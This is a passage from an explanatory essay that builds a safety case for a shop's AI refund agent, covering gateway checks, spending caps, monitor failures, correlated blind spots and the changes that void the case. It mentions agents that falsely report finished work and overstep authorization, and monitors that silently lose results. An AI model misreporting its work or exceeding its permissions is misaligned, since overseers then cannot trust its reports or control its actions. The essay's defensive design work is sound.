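The second half means the refund agent can't close a case as "refunded" until the provider's record shows the refund. This works well against false claims of success, which a permission rule doesn't address. Ng and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and found that only two required such evidence before accepting finished work. One was GitHub's coding agent, which relies on the developer's own tests, and the other was a benchmark. Most of the rest recorded useful evidence but left users to check it.

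They also surveyed 52 public incidents from 2016 to early 2026 that involved AI agents or language models. They judged that working safeguards of this kind would have fully prevented 40 and limited the harm in 11. They attributed only one to the model's own goals. The survey shows that many public failures had an identifiable missing safeguard, but there are reasons not to read too much into 40 out of 52:

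- Ng and colleagues already knew what had gone wrong in each case, so it was easy to name a safeguard that would have helped. A shop has to choose its safeguards beforehand.
- The count assumes that the safeguards work. In Zabolotnii's second set of cases, checks missed about a quarter of the faults they were meant to catch.
- Incidents that good training prevented never became public, so the survey can't show how much training helps. In AuthorizationBench, some combinations of model and setup overstepped more than twice as often as others.

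The survey also doesn't settle the argument about static bounds. The safeguards it covers include fixed permissions and sandboxes as well as monitors, and the headline figures don't show which incidents fixed permissions alone would have prevented.

### False alarms, complexity and shared failures

Every extra check can block a deserved refund. If five checks each wrongly refuse 2% of deserved refunds, and their errors are independent, about 10% of deserved refunds go to an employee. The shop can probably handle this, since an ordinary day has only about 24 refunds of $50. Zabolotnii warns that blocking whenever a check fails can do harm, for example by delaying medical care.

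Adding checks also adds software that can fail without anyone noticing. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) documents 18 cases, across 11 groups of AI safety projects, in which a safeguard never received some of the evidence it needed. In one, a detector recognized a dangerous pattern, but the surrounding software lost the result before deciding whether to block the action, and the application kept running normally. The shop can test for this by regularly sending a harmless request that the gateway should refuse and checking that it does.

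Checks can also fail together. Suppose the agent writes ten harmful emails a day and each of two readers misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful email gets past both about every ten days. If both readers are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, one could get through every day. Zabolotnii's strict rule and the tuned weighted sum missed exactly the same cases because they used the same detectors. The shop should therefore use different sources for checks that are meant to back each other up. For example, its alert for unusual refund totals should use the provider's records instead of the gateway's own log.

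### Is a rule with a counter still a static bound?

A defender of static bounds could reply that the $2,000 cap is also a fixed rule, which the shop approved before launch, so a case that relies on it still relies on static bounds. This is true of the rule's text. The difference is in what the decision depends on:

- Memoryless rule: decision = f(a)
- Rule with a counter: decision = f(a, s)

The function f is fixed in both rules, and a is the requested action. The second rule also depends on s, the record of what has happened so far, which changes as the agent works. So besides reading the second rule, the reviewer needs evidence that s is correct.

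Someone could still call both rules static, but the shop would need the same evidence as before, and reviewers could no longer use the word "static" to identify the rules they can judge by reading. The wider definition also wouldn't help with harms that no counter tracks, such as a false email.

The new label also doesn't provide the stronger guarantees of rules that software can check before launch. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that static methods can give guarantees before an agent runs, but only for limited workflows specified in advance. Runtime monitors work in more situations but guarantee only the next step or a short stretch of steps.

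### The written case

The shop's combined case could look like this. The tests are examples of what the shop would have to show.

- **Main claim:** In this shop, the refund agent won't cause more harm than the shop has agreed to accept.
  - **Claim 1:** Every refund and email goes through the gateway.
    - Evidence: A refund request sent directly from the agent's machine to the provider fails.
    - Defeater: An engineer gives the agent a second payment password. Answer: The shop checks the list of passwords every week.
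  - **Claim 2:** The shop loses at most $2,000 in any 24 hours, and at most $16,000 before someone finds a leak.
    - Evidence: With $50 left in the budget, ten copies of the agent request a refund at the same moment and only one goes out. Weekly reconciliation finds undeserved refunds that the tester has planted.
    - Defeater: False complaints about broken items leave no record to compare. Answer: None yet. The $16,000 limit doesn't hold for these refunds, which could continue at up to $2,000 a day.
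  - **Claim 3:** Each refund agrees with the shop's records when it goes out, and goes to the card originally charged.
    - Evidence: The gateway refuses a refund after a fraud alert, a late delivery or a missing return, and a change of card on the account has no effect.
    - Defeater: The delivery company updates its records only at night. Answer: The gateway holds refunds for lost parcels until the next update.
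  - **Claim 4:** Harmful emails are rare, and the agent gives no safety advice of its own.
    - Evidence: A reviewer found no harmful emails in 300 test replies, and the agent passed every question about an overheating charger to an employee.
    - Defeater: The true rate could still be 1%, and hostile customers write messages unlike the tests. Answer: None yet.
  - **Claim 5:** An employee can stop the agent within five minutes at any hour, and no queued refund goes out afterward.
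    - Evidence: The shop holds unannounced drills, including one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.
    - Defeater: The employee on duty misses the alert. Answer: The daily cap still applies.
  - **Claim 6:** No customer waits more than 14 days for a refund after a return.
    - Evidence: With the agent switched off, an employee receives an alert for every overdue refund.
    - Defeater: The alerts go to someone who has left the company. Answer: A second person receives any alert that nobody has answered within a day.

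The fixed rules contribute most to claims 1 and 3, and the other four claims depend mainly on runtime controls. Claim 4 is the weakest because the shop can't cap the harm one email could do. A reviewer could reasonably approve the refunds and reject the free-form emails. The shop would then have to go back to templates or decide openly that faster replies are worth the risk.

### Changes that void the case

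The case applies only to the system that the shop tested. Any of these changes should void it until someone has reviewed the parts affected:

- **A new tool, or a change inside an old one.** *Matoi* (2026) describes an approved operation for customer support that keeps its name after an update makes it export data as well. The permission list looks the same, so the shop has to check what each tool does, then pool the permissions again.
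- **A new model.** The shop has to repeat the email tests and, if the new model is more capable, look again for gaps in the gateway.
- **A new environment.** This includes a different payment provider, a new network connection or an update to the agent's framework. AID-Guard's guarantee likewise depends on an up-to-date list of every program, password and connection that could produce the protected action.
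- **More volume.** If the shop grows and raises its cap to $6,000, the possible loss before weekly reconciliation finds a leak rises from $16,000 to $48,000. Employees who could read 59 flagged emails a day may not manage 180.
- **A new delegate.** If the refund agent starts passing work to another agent, the shop has to check that both draw on the same budget and that a stop reaches both.

People forget to report such changes, so the shop can automate part of the check. The gateway can store the version numbers of the model, the tools and the rules that the reviewer approved. If a version in use no longer matches the stored number, the gateway can send every refund to an employee until someone updates the case.
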